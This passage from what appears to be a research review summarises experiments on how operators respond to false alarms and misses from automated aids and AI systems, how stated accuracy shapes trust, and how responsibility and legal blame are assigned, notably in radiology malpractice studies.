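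Huegli and colleagues varied only which bags got wrong alarms. In one group, they were all harmless bags. In another, they were all bags with a gun or knife outside the frame marking the suspected bomb, an error known as a miscue. A third group had half of each. Miscues raised the share of knives that screeners missed by about eight percentage points. The increase was smaller for guns, which are easier to spot. Screeners probably missed more weapons because some of them examined the frame, decided it didn't contain a bomb, and stopped searching.

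Because the number of missed bombs was the same in all three groups, the study can't show whether false alarms are worse than misses. It does show that a false alarm about one threat can make a person miss another. A developer who scored the detector only on explosives would count 32 false alarms in each condition and overlook the difference in knives found.

The screeners used the detector sensibly in other respects, accepting correct alarms far more often than wrong ones. They also found 90% to 93% of all the bombs, so on average they must have found at least 60% of those the detector missed. Their trust ratings were low, at about 3 out of 7, and did not differ between the groups.

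### Why the results differ

An aid's errors do much more harm when the operator is busy with other tasks. In the eye-tracking study, every group of pilots detected every failure when they weren't busy, whatever errors their aid made. The groups differed greatly only when a failure interrupted the inspection of a target. A developer who tested the same aids on people with no other tasks would have concluded that the errors did no harm.

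A false alarm is also less of a burden when the operator can dismiss it with a glance. Dixon and colleagues' students had to do arithmetic to check an alarm, and the experimenters timed them to a fraction of a second. Wickens and Colcombe's pilots could look at a display a few degrees away that marked the three-mile limit with a ring, and waiting a little could make their judgement more accurate.

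Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) tested whether false alarms do more harm than misses because they are easier to notice. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, they made the two errors equally noticeable in a drone collision-avoidance task with 68 participants. Both errors then reduced trust by similar amounts. Compliance was lower with the false-alarm-prone aid and reliance was lower with the miss-prone one, much as the original theory predicts.

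This suggests that visibility explains part of the extra damage from false alarms, but it may not explain all of it. Bartlett and McCarley cite earlier evidence that people underused aids prone to false alarms more than aids prone to misses, even when the two errors looked alike. *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (Yamani, 2025), a presentation that covers the drone experiment, reports that false alarms lowered compliance more than misses did, and that misses lowered reliance more than false alarms did. Each error may therefore also have had a smaller effect on the other behaviour. Trust statistically accounted for the effect of errors on compliance, but not on reliance.

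Pooled results also suggest that, to a first approximation, false alarms and misses have separate effects. In a meta-analysis of earlier experiments, Schuler (*Navigating Imperfect Automation*, 2024) found that operators were more likely to act on an alarm without checking when more of the alarms were correct, and more likely to accept silence without checking when more of the silences were correct. In a further experiment with five groups of 25 people, participants adapted independently to the reliability of alarms and of silences. Misses may prompt more checking than false alarms. In the meta-analysis, checking rose more steeply as silences became less reliable than as alarms did (coefficients of −0.90 and −0.52), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

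The base rate may matter most outside the laboratory. Real cases made up half of the trials in Dixon and colleagues' experiment, about half of the aircraft in the pilot experiments and 24% of the screeners' images. With conflicts that common, Wickens and Colcombe's lower threshold made an attractive trade, adding six false alerts and removing six misses for every 80 aircraft. If only 1% of aircraft were on a conflicting path, their reported hit rates and false alarm rates would imply more than 130 extra false alerts for each miss avoided. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to systems where conflicts are that rare. Yamani makes a similar point about the drone experiment, describing the unreliable aids' error rate of about 30% as unrealistically high.

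False alarms are likely to burden operators more than misses when real cases are rare, checks are slow and other work is waiting. When real cases are common and a check takes only a glance, an aid that often misses cases can easily be more tiring than one that often raises false alarms, because the operator has to watch constantly.

### What a short session leaves out

The experimenters chose which errors each aid made, so they could compare aids that were equally accurate but made different types of error. Records from a working checkpoint rarely allow that comparison. Simulations are therefore good evidence that the type of error affects attention and response time. They are weaker evidence about the size of the effect, partly because the groups were small. Dixon and colleagues, for example, divided 32 students among four conditions.

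Practice also changes how people use an aid. Schuler and Yang, in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, followed 41 students through 100 ten-second trials with an aid whose alarms were right 70% of the time and whose silences were right 84% of the time. Between the first 25 trials and the last 25, the share of alarms the students acted on without checking rose from 29% to 54%, and the share of silences they accepted without checking rose from 44% to 65%. The students learned to save attention by checking less, and their scores on the other task improved while their scores for detecting threats stayed about the same.

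Most students either rarely or almost always acted without checking, which the averages don't show. By the last quarter, 16 students acted on more than 90% of alarms without checking, and 15 did so on fewer than 10%. Only ten were in between, so few students were near the average of 54%. The task took about 17 minutes, excluding practice and breaks, which is too short to show how often an operator would act without checking after a year.

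Feedback also differs in real work. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, the screen flashed green or red after every trial, so students soon learned of any miss they had failed to catch. A baggage screener who opens a flagged bag and finds a hair dryer learns at once that the alarm was false, but may never hear about a pistol that went through. Operators in real jobs may therefore lose confidence in alarms faster than the experiments suggest, and keep relying on a detector's silence for longer than they should.

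The stakes were also artificial, since a student who missed a failure lost at most part of a small bonus. Such experiments can show which error takes more of an operator's time and attention, but an aid that is easier to work with may still be the wrong choice if a single miss can kill someone.

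## Experiments on the figures operators are shown and the risks they perceive

An operator may know a system's performance only from a figure in a manual or a sales brochure. Researchers have tested how such a figure changes people's behaviour, how long that effect lasts once they start using the system, and why some errors seem more dangerous than others.

### One detector described in three ways

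Du and colleagues gave 60 university students two tasks at once. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair and reported a threat whenever a person appeared in a set of four drone photographs. They could see only one task at a time, and each switch between displays took half a second. At the start of every ten-second trial, a detector either announced "Danger" or stayed silent.

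Each student did 50 trials with a weak detector (*d′* of 1.5) and 50 with a strong one (*d′* of 3). The experimenters described the detectors in one of three ways: by their predictive values, by their overall accuracy, or by their hit rates and correct rejection rates (the correct rejection rate is another name for specificity). They explained the figures, had the students calculate an example, and kept the figures on the screen throughout. With the weak detector, the results were:

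| | Predictive values | Overall accuracy | Hit and correct rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures on the screen | 54% of alarms and 92% of silences correct | 74% correct | 87% of threats flagged, 69% of harmless trials passed |
| Reliance (silences accepted without checking) | 84% | 47% | 38% |
| Compliance (alarms reported without checking) | 18% | 32% | 33% |
| Trust rating, out of 100 | 53 | 53 | 59 |
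| Detection accuracy | 86% | 84% | 85% |
| Average tracking error | 58 | 60 | 68 |
| Total score, out of 15 | 11.0 | 10.6 | 9.9 |

The weak detector gave no alarm on 26 trials and missed a threat on two of them. Students who saw the predictive values mostly accepted the lack of an alarm and continued tracking. Those who saw the hit and correct rejection rates checked for threats themselves on most of these trials, which made them worse at tracking and no better at finding threats. Across both detectors, their total scores were significantly lower than those of either other group. The groups did not differ significantly in compliance, trust or detection accuracy.

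Du and colleagues count compliance only when students accepted an alarm without checking it, so the low compliance figures do not mean that students ignored most alarms. Checking first was sensible with the weak detector because nearly half of its alarms were false.

The students seem to have taken the nearest available figure as the chance that a silence was correct. Across both detectors, the figures they could have read that way were 97%, 92%, 90%, 89%, 74% and 69%, and the matching reliance rates fell in the same order: 91%, 84%, 80%, 60%, 47% and 38%. Only the 97% and the 92% were actually the share of silences that were correct. Students who saw the hit and correct rejection rates could not work out that share, because the experimenters did not tell them the base rate.

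Du and colleagues treat 92% as the ideal reliance rate for the weak detector, because 92% of its silences were correct. But students could not tell which silences were wrong, so the best policy was to check either all of them or none. A check could gain at most 5 points, and only on the one silence in 13 when the detector had missed a threat. The average gain was therefore less than 0.4 points, and each check took time away from tracking.

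The experiment is stronger evidence against quoting hit rates alone than for preferring predictive values to overall accuracy, because the groups shown predictive values and overall accuracy had similar total scores. The 30% base rate of threats probably helped the accuracy group. If only 1% of trials had contained a threat, the weak detector's overall accuracy would have been 69%, but it would have been correct 99.8% of the time when it gave no alarm and only about 3% of the time when it gave one. Overall accuracy would then have been a poor guide to the reliability of either response. Du and colleagues expect predictive values to be more useful at low base rates, but they did not test this.

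### Published accuracy and the user's own experience

Operators may start with a published accuracy figure, but they also see how well the system does on their own cases. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, call these the stated and the observed accuracy. They had 1,994 online workers predict whether people at a speed-dating event wanted to see their date again. After each prediction, the workers saw a model's prediction and could switch to it.

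The researchers told some participants nothing about the model's accuracy and told the others that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%. The model's predictions were the same for everyone. Halfway through the 40 cases, all participants learned that the model had been right on 80% of them so far.

Before this feedback, participants who had read a figure of 90% or 95% switched to the model's prediction more often than the rest. The stated figure explained about 6% of the variation in how often people switched before the feedback, but only 1.4% afterwards. Paying participants ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference at either stage.

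In a further experiment with 757 people, the model's stated accuracy still affected trust after participants learned that the model had been right every time. When they learned that it had been right only 55% of the time, stated accuracies of 60% and 90% no longer produced a detectable difference in trust. Yet when Yin and colleagues compared stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, with 1,042 new participants, the stated figure had some effect even at an observed accuracy of 55%. Seeing poor results therefore reduces the effect of a high stated accuracy but may not eliminate it. An exploratory analysis also suggests that people compared the model's performance with their own. Their trust rose if the model had done better than they had, except when it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy.

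Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, repeated the speed-dating task with 1,224 people and added a confidence score to each of the model's predictions. The table shows the effect, in standard deviations, of each kind of information after participants had seen the model's results.

| | Belief that the predictions were correct | How often people switched to them | Self-reported trust |
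|---|---|---|---|
| High rather than low confidence scores | 0.56 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Stated accuracy of 90% rather than 60% | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.10 (uncertain) |
| Observed accuracy of 95% rather than 55% | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Observed accuracy had by far the largest effect on what people did, though partly because its comparison covers 40 percentage points instead of 30. Higher stated accuracy made people switch more often only when observed accuracy was also high.

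Rechkemmer and Yin warn that it may be irrational to rely so heavily on 20 cases. A model that is right 80% of the time can easily score anywhere from 65% to 95% on a sample of that size. But the user's own cases are the relevant ones, and a developer's test set may not resemble them. A sensible operator would consider both figures and give more weight to experience as the cases add up.

In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found that familiar analogies made a stated accuracy easier to understand, but that better understanding did not necessarily improve reliance or team performance.

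### Learning without a running score

In the speed-dating experiments, the researchers gave participants a percentage for the AI's accuracy. Most operators have to estimate accuracy themselves, and they are slow to revise their estimates. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tracked 240 people's estimates of an AI's accuracy as it checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about images. The researchers had scripted the AI's outputs, so they could compare each estimate with the one Bayes' rule would give.

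People revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes. Suppose someone initially believes that the AI is right 80% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if it came from ten observed cases. If the AI is then right on five of the next ten, Bayes' rule lowers the estimate to 65%. Someone who revised it half as far would still estimate 72.5%.

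The estimates also carried over to tasks where the AI's accuracy was different. People whose estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate three to four points higher. Since these estimates strongly predicted whether people accepted the AI's output, people may trust an assistant too much as a travel agent because it is good at grammar.

Without feedback, people may learn nothing about an adviser's reliability. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 difficult two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. Some assistants always argued for the correct answer, and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful assistants persuaded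 them 67% of the time and the unhelpful ones 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the helpful assistants had no reliable advantage.

Most participants who learned to tell the assistants apart began with high trust and lost it as they learned of the errors. Five conversations is a small number, and faulty products are not typically instructed to argue for falsehoods. But many operators get no more feedback than the participants who never saw the answers.

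Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people who know nothing about a model's performance judge it partly by whether it agrees with them on cases where they feel confident. Agreement is a reasonable test only if the person is usually right when confident. If an officer and a detector mistake the same objects for weapons, the officer will see a lot of agreement and may conclude that the detector is excellent.

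Feedback can also lower trust. *Role of Effective Communication in Trust Building* (Khan and Buck, 2019), a report on research for the US Air Force, describes a simulated drone game with 57 players. Half of the players learned after each warning whether it had been true or false. They trusted the system less than the other players did and felt worse about it. Khan and Buck think this effect might protect against overreliance, but they also suggest that withholding feedback could be used to increase operators' trust. That would be a poor method, because the results of Jones and colleagues suggest that people without feedback may trust a bad system as readily as a good one.

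### Probabilities and warnings on single outputs

Operators cannot tell from an average which outputs are wrong. Developers can instead show the system's confidence in each output, but people have trouble using it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 100 people ten visual puzzles each. Participants who worked alone solved 25% of them. The others, who saw answers from an AI that was right on 60% of the puzzles, solved between 54% and 61%. Their scores did not differ significantly whether they saw only the AI's answer or also an explanation, a heat map of the image, or the AI's probability for every option.

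The probabilities may have helped people catch errors. Participants who saw them corrected 38% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 16% for those who read an explanation written by the AI, but the differences among the groups fell just short of statistical significance. Written explanations worked best on logic questions, which Cohen and colleagues gave to 80 people. Participants who read the AI's explanations got 73% right, compared with 47% for those who saw probabilities and 49% for those who saw only the AI's answer.

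The puzzle solvers did not fully use the information in the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues applied a rule to the solvers' answers that took the AI's answer if its leading option was far enough ahead of the runner-up, and otherwise kept the person's. The rule would have scored 70%, compared with the solvers' 61%. They devised it after the experiment, so it might do less well on new puzzles.

A warning in words can have a large effect if it appears on the incorrect outputs. In Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley's *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 people judged recorded moves by an AI that placed puzzle pieces following a person's instructions. People who read only the AI's usual messages accepted 78% of its wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones. When the researchers added precise descriptions of the chosen pieces, along with expressions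 of doubt on moves they knew to be wrong, acceptance of wrong moves fell to 36%, while people still accepted 74% of correct ones.

When an AI system is deployed, its wrong moves are not known in advance. Poelitz and colleagues placed warnings according to the AI's own uncertainty, which was barely better than chance at identifying errors. They found that these warnings could do more harm than good. People deferred to them without making better decisions.

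### Why some misses seem worse than others

People who judge an AI system consider some misses worse than others, although the hit rate weights them all equally. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) ran three experiments in which participants rated an AI that appeared to detect people near railway tracks. Müller made all the detections by hand to control which people the AI missed.

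In the first experiment, 33 participants watched 48 sequences of ten images, with a red highlight over each person the AI had supposedly detected. They rated how well the AI had done its job from 0 to 100 and explained their ratings. Some of the people it missed were small, partly hidden or in an unusual posture, and others were in plain sight. An instruction video explained that the AI only detected people and could not judge whether they might step onto the tracks. The later experiments added false alarms, first in separate sequences and then alongside misses.

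The ratings varied with the type of error, how understandable it was, how many images it affected and how many people were present. But where people were in relation to the tracks had the strongest influence, and participants knew the AI could not take this into account.

Müller concludes that people sometimes evaluate more than the task the AI was given. Participants may have reasonably judged the AI's safety instead of answering the question on the screen, because they had also learned from the video that the study was about how people evaluate the safety of AI systems. For safety, missing a person on the tracks matters far more than missing one on the platform.

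Two detectors with the same hit rate could get very different ratings if one missed people on platforms and the other missed people on the tracks. An overall rating combines judgements of the detector and of the danger, so an auditor who wants both should ask for them separately.

### Which errors people say they would accept

What happens after an alarm also affects which errors people will tolerate. Kay, Patel and Kientz, in *How Good is 85%?* (2015), described imaginary products to 50 people and asked how acceptable each would be at 16 combinations of precision and recall. The answers were best predicted by a weighted average of the two:

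*P*^α × *R*^(1 − α)

Here *P* is precision (the positive predictive value), *R* is recall (the hit rate), and α is the weight people give to precision. If α is below 0.5, they care more about catching every case than avoiding false alarms.

One group judged two versions of a home alarm that recognises members of the household. When it saw a stranger, one version sent the owner a text message and the other called the police. The estimated α was 0.42 for the text message and 0.53 for the police call. The effect of this difference is easiest to see by applying the formula to two detectors with opposite faults:

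| When the alarm detects a stranger | Catches every stranger, but half its alarms are false | Has no false alarms, but misses half of all strangers |
|---|---|---|
| It texts the owner | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| It calls the police | 0.69 | 0.72 |

People would prefer the detector with false alarms if it only sent a text, but would slightly prefer the one with misses if it called the police. The second preference is uncertain, but there is better evidence that people's preferences differ between the two versions of the alarm. A developer could therefore make the same detector more acceptable by changing what its alarms do. However, Kay and colleagues did not ask about precision below 50%, and precision can be much lower than that where real cases are rare, as with the baggage detector's 16%.

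Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, had people try a working email assistant that highlighted meeting requests. It was right only half the time, well below the 75% that people expected in a preliminary test. One version mostly made false alarms and the other mostly missed requests. Participants found the version that mostly missed requests less accurate and less acceptable, although the researchers, like many developers, had expected people to prefer fewer false alarms.

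Kocielnik and colleagues think this is because some errors take more effort to correct than others. A user can ignore an unnecessary highlight, but has to enter a missed meeting by hand. In the simulator experiments, by contrast, false alarms did the most damage when checking them took effort. Kocielnik and colleagues also tried to prepare users for errors by stating the assistant's accuracy, showing examples of how it worked, or letting users adjust its threshold. This made the version with few false alarms more acceptable to them.

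Khan and Buck report that information about a drone system's performance affected people's reasoning differently depending on the level of risk. The effect of imagining themselves as the system's operator or as its administrator also varied with risk. In high-risk scenarios, people expected to feel more nervous and resentful, and less proud, than in medium- or low-risk ones.

In a related experiment, 163 people with no experience of drones watched a video about a system they were asked to imagine operating. Those who heard about its performance thought it more capable. Those who heard how it worked thought it more capable and also thought it had more integrity. Confidence in the safeguards around the system also raised people's opinion of it, so the same accuracy figure may reassure operators in one organisation and not in another. These were all reactions to imagined situations, and someone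 who expects to feel nervous may still use the system.

### Willingness to use a system and actual use

Kay and colleagues compared real and imagined use by asking 22 people about rain forecasts. Participants rated the weather apps and websites they already used, whose true accuracy the researchers knew, and then rated imaginary versions of one of them with different error rates. At the same level of accuracy, participants found the real forecasts more acceptable than the imaginary ones. Their ratings of the real forecasts also depended less on accuracy. The correlation between ratings of accuracy and usefulness was 0.98 for the imaginary forecasts and 0.37 for the real ones.

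Part of the reason is probably that convenience and ease of use matter more once people are using a product. Selection may also contribute, since anyone who found an app's forecasts unacceptable could already have deleted it. A survey about hypothetical error rates may therefore indicate fairly well which errors people dislike, but exaggerate how much accuracy alone will determine whether they use the product.

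Asking people whether they trust a system has a similar weakness, because a developer who relied on their answers could misjudge how they would use it. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, students who saw hit and correct rejection rates gave the weak detector slightly higher trust ratings than the other groups, but relied on it least. Rechkemmer and Yin found that high confidence scores made people believe a model's predictions but did not make people more likely to follow them.

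Observing how people respond to single outputs is better, but it does not measure adoption either. Participants could reject a prediction or check for a problem when the detector raised no alarm, but they could not switch the detector off permanently or persuade a manager to cancel the contract. Only records from workplaces such as hospitals can show whether a radiologist still consults an AI tool after a year.

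## Experiments on responsibility and blame

How much an operator contributes to a decision can differ from how much they feel they contributed, and both can differ from how much other people blame them after a failure. Researchers have measured actual and perceived contribution in laboratory tasks, but they have studied blame mostly by asking people to judge written stories about accidents and missed diagnoses.

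### What operators contribute and what they think they contribute

Douer and Meyer tested their responsibility model, ResQu, on students who played factory quality inspectors. Each item appeared on screen as a rectangle. Four items in ten were defective, and these tended to be taller. A small square showed a system's classification, red for defective and green for intact. Students gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

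The first experiment had 60 students. Half saw rectangles that were hard to tell apart (*d′* = 1), and half saw easier ones (*d′* = 2.3). Every student worked with both a weak system (*d′* = 1) and a strong one (*d′* = 2.3).

| | Responsibility predicted for an ideal operator | Responsibility measured from students' decisions | Students' own rating of their contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak student, weak system | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
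| Weak student, strong system | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong student, weak system | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong student, strong system | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The model's predictions were least accurate for weak students who had a strong system. These students should have followed the system nearly always, but they often overruled it. Their decisions had a *d′* of 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the system alone, so they would have scored better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the colour of the square. Douer and Meyer think the students overestimated their own ability.

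The last column averages answers to three questions, such as whether students had relied more on the system than on themselves. It measures a sense of contribution, which is different from feeling answerable for harm.

In the second experiment, Douer and Meyer changed only the system's threshold. Thirty new students worked on the harder rectangles with two versions of the strong system. One version's threshold suited the students' payoffs, and the other's was so low that the system flagged 80% of all items.

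| | Matched threshold | Very low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 87% | 99.6% |
| False alarm rate | 13% | 65% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 82% | 51% |
| Share of silences that were correct | 91% | 99% |
| Predicted responsibility | 12% | 73% |
| Measured responsibility | 43% | 85% |
| Students' rating of their own contribution (1–7) | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| Students' rating of the system's ability (1–7) | 5.9 | 3.6 |

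Lowering the threshold doubled the students' measured share of the decisions. It also made the system seem much less capable, although both versions separated defective items from intact ones equally well.

Some of the students' distrust was justified, because even an ideal operator would have reached a *d′* of only 1.4 with the low threshold, compared with 2.3 with the matched one. But the students reached only 1.0, which they could have managed without the system. They used the red signals almost optimally and made poor use of the green ones. Fewer than one in a hundred items marked green were defective, yet the students' average cut-off implies that they rejected roughly one in seven of them. Dixon and colleagues' students made a similar mistake when they kept watching a gauge although their aid never missed a failure.

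Across the six conditions, the correlation between predicted and measured responsibility was 0.98, and the correlation between measured responsibility and the students' own ratings was 0.94. The model ranked the conditions well but did not predict the levels accurately. It predicted 12% where the students' measured responsibility twice exceeded 40%. A designer using the model would greatly underestimate how often unskilled operators would overrule a superior system.

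In Douer and Meyer's experiments, the students' sense of their own contribution depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had actually contributed. An advertised accuracy figure might therefore change operators' sense of responsibility, even if it didn't change what they do. The experiments didn't test this, because the students were given no such figure.

### Overseers with only one option

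Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, studied people whose choices an AI had narrowed. They analysed results from 274 participants who oversaw a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten videos, the drone ran into a problem, such as bad weather, and the participant had seven seconds to pick an action or reject them all. The screen listed six actions each time. One group could choose any of them. For the other groups, the AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one to choose from.

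In the last video, the drone crashed whatever the participant did. Afterwards, participants left with a single action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else. They also felt less strongly that they had caused it or could have foreseen it. Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference to how responsible participants felt.

The paper is inconsistent on whether participants shifted responsibility to the AI. Its abstract reports no change, but in its results the one-action and six-action groups differed significantly in how responsible they held the system. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ.

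Participants with one action also made better decisions in the first nine videos, because the only action the AI left them was the correct one. Cutting the choice from six actions to two did not detectably improve decisions. So none of the designs both improved decisions and left people feeling as responsible as they did with a free choice.

Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options as long as a meaningful choice remains, but they worry that some designers will offer a "pseudo-choice" instead. In their last video, nobody could have saved the drone, yet people who had chosen between two useless actions felt more responsible than people who had only one. So an organisation could probably make its operators feel responsible by adding a second button that doesn't help, which makes the feeling poor evidence that they have any control.

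### How observers and managers judge operators

In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2022) had 30 pairs of students do the factory inspection task. One student in each pair made the decisions while the other sat behind and watched. The two agreed fairly well about how good each system was and how much the decision-maker contributed, but they differed over bad results. The decision-makers tended to blame them on the system more than on their own limitations, and the observers gave too little weight to what the system could do.

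Douer and Meyer suggest showing performance figures to both operators and their managers to correct these biases. The experiment didn't test that remedy.

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) examines an Israeli cheese factory. Sensors on its 30 milk containers alert the control room when a container is empty, and the operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor short-circuits and reports a container as empty when it still holds milk. Flushing it ruins the milk, at an average cost of 5,040 shekels. Each container empties 4.8 times a day, so 99.975% of the alerts are correct.

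An operator who doubts an alert can climb the container and look inside, which delays production by 15 minutes and costs about 750 shekels. The operators estimated that, 90% of the time, they could tell from memory whether a container was empty. Even when an operator believes there is milk left, the alert is 99.8% likely to be correct. Flushing then has an expected loss of about 11 shekels, compared with about 748 for checking. An operator therefore minimises expected losses by following every alert, and one who does so has a ResQu responsibility of zero.

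Douer and colleagues then described three incidents to five people who worked at the factory:

- An operator obeyed a false alert and destroyed milk worth 10,000 shekels. The control-room operator who judged this case assigned little responsibility. The shift supervisor assigned full responsibility, and the quality manager, the chief financial officer and a production worker gave similar ratings.
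- An operator obeyed a false alert that was more plausible, at a cost of 2,000 shekels. The supervisor and the two managers now assigned only part of the responsibility to the operator, while the production worker still assigned all of it.
- An operator doubted a correct alert and went to check, at a cost of 750 shekels. Most of the five approved of the check, but the supervisor, the chief financial officer and the production worker held the operator responsible for the delay anyway.

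Three of the five people therefore blamed the operator both for obeying an alert and for checking one. Douer and colleagues rightly call the answers anecdotal, given the small sample.

The managers also had a better argument than the calculation suggests. In the first incident, the supervisor had filled the container half an hour earlier, and several respondents thought the operator should have called to ask. The model includes only flushing and climbing, and a phone call costs much less than 750 shekels. The managers were judging one alert they knew to be false, but as a routine, calling would rarely be worthwhile. The factory gets about 144 of these alerts a day, and obeying one loses about 1.3 shekels on average, so a call would have to cost less than that.

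In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, members of the public read about a crash and rated the responsibility of the driver, the car and its manufacturer from 0 to 100. They blamed the driver most, although they recognised that the automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash.

One explanation is that people look for a broken rule before they consider who could have prevented the harm. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham gave 628 people stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions. People blamed whoever had violated a norm, whether human or machine. In the last of the three studies, more blame for one meant less for the other. If this is right, an error rate could affect blame by changing people's idea of what a careful operator would have done.

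### Mock jurors and missed diagnoses

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues at Brown University and elsewhere tested the effect of error rates directly in a 2025 study in the journal *NEJM AI*. The participants were 1,334 members of the public acting as jurors. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed and 682 about one who missed a cancer. In both stories the radiologist was being sued. Participants said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and a "no" counted as siding with the patient.

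The researchers randomly divided participants among five versions of each story. One version had no AI. In the other four, an AI either found the abnormality or missed it too, and participants either learned one of its error rates or did not. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

| | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
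| AI also missed it; 1% of its "all clear" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; 50% of its alarms are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A radiologist who overrode a correct alarm fared worse than one who worked without AI, by 17 percentage points in the brain-bleed case and 13 in the cancer case. Agreeing with an AI that was also wrong did not clearly protect the radiologist. In the brain-bleed case, the figure was 50% for a radiologist who agreed with the AI and 56.3% for one who worked without it, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.33).

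In the brain-bleed case, telling participants that half of the AI's alarms were false reduced the share siding with the patient by 24 percentage points, to a level not significantly different from the result without AI. Telling them that the AI was wrong in only 1% of the cases it did not flag reduced the share by 16 points when the radiologist had agreed with the AI.

The cancer case gives much weaker support. Disclosure lowered the shares by about six and seven points, and differences of that size can easily arise by chance with roughly 136 people in each group. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that participants may have thought the two illnesses and their outcomes differed in severity. A defence lawyer could not count on a disclosed error rate to help in every case.

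### Whether higher precision makes an override harder to defend

These results suggest that a developer who improves a detector's precision and advertises the improvement would also make each override look worse. An operator who dismisses an alarm can point to all the other false ones if half of the detector's alarms are false, but has more to explain if 95% are correct.

The brain-bleed result fits this inference but does not establish it, because Bernstein and colleagues disclosed only one false discovery rate and compared participants who saw it with participants who saw no figure. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect". If the participants who saw no figure assumed that nearly every alarm was correct, the experiment in effect compared high precision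 with low precision, but their assumptions were not measured.

The researchers favour another explanation, that any mention of errors may remind people that reading scans is uncertain and make them more forgiving. If so, jurors told that only 5% of alarms were false would also be more lenient towards the radiologist than jurors who saw no figure. If jurors instead use the rate to judge whether the override was sensible, a 5% rate should do little to help the radiologist, and might even hurt.

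The result for the 1% false omission rate is compatible with both explanations. Disclosing the rate reminds people that the AI makes mistakes, but it also makes agreeing with the AI look reasonable, because the AI is right 99% of the time when it flags nothing. Disclosing a much higher false omission rate would help distinguish the two explanations, as would testing several false discovery rates, such as 5%, 50% and 84%. None of the liability experiments described here varied a disclosed rate across several values, so the claim that blame rises steadily with advertised precision is plausible but untested.

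Jurors could reasonably think this way, up to a point. The false discovery rate describes what the radiologist knew before looking at the scan, and a less reliable alert leaves more room for the radiologist's own judgement. Yet a 50% chance of a brain bleed is a strong reason to look carefully, particularly if a negative reading means the patient will get a drug that makes bleeding worse. Whether the radiologist was careless also depends on how visible the bleed was.

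Even if the inference is correct, a less precise system would not necessarily make an operator safer. In Douer and Meyer's second experiment, the version with more false alarms led students to depart from the system's output much more often. Operators might be blamed less for each mistaken override but make more of them.

### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result

Bernstein's group also tested whether a change in the radiologist's routine would affect jurors. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the study, which *Nature Health* published in March 2026. The story was again about a missed brain bleed that an AI had flagged. The 282 participants read that the radiologist had looked at the scan either once, after seeing the AI's result, or twice, before and after seeing it.

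In the group's preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of the 142 participants (75%) who read about a single look sided with the patient, compared with 74 of the 140 (53%) who read about two looks. The first figure closely matches the 73% in the earlier experiment, which makes the penalty for overriding a correct alarm more credible. The second is close to the earlier result for a radiologist with no AI, as AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) points out, although that comparison is between participants recruited for different studies.

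The two stories differed in how many times the radiologist looked at the scan and in whether the radiologist had formed an opinion before seeing the AI's result. According to the preprint, either difference could explain the effect. The distinction matters in practice because a second look takes time on every scan, while asking for a quick opinion before revealing the AI's result might take very little.

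Participants evidently gave more weight to the radiologist's effort in looking twice than to missing the bleed twice, which could also be seen as worse than missing it once. A hospital could therefore reduce its radiologists' legal risk by having them look twice, even if they found no more bleeds. This experiment can't show whether looking twice finds more.

Radiologists can also protect themselves by not overriding the AI. Baird told Penn State that the penalty for wrongly disagreeing with the AI gives them a reason to go along with an alarm they think is false. Patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of unnecessary follow-up tests, and everyone shares the cost.

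### Accepting or rejecting treatment advice

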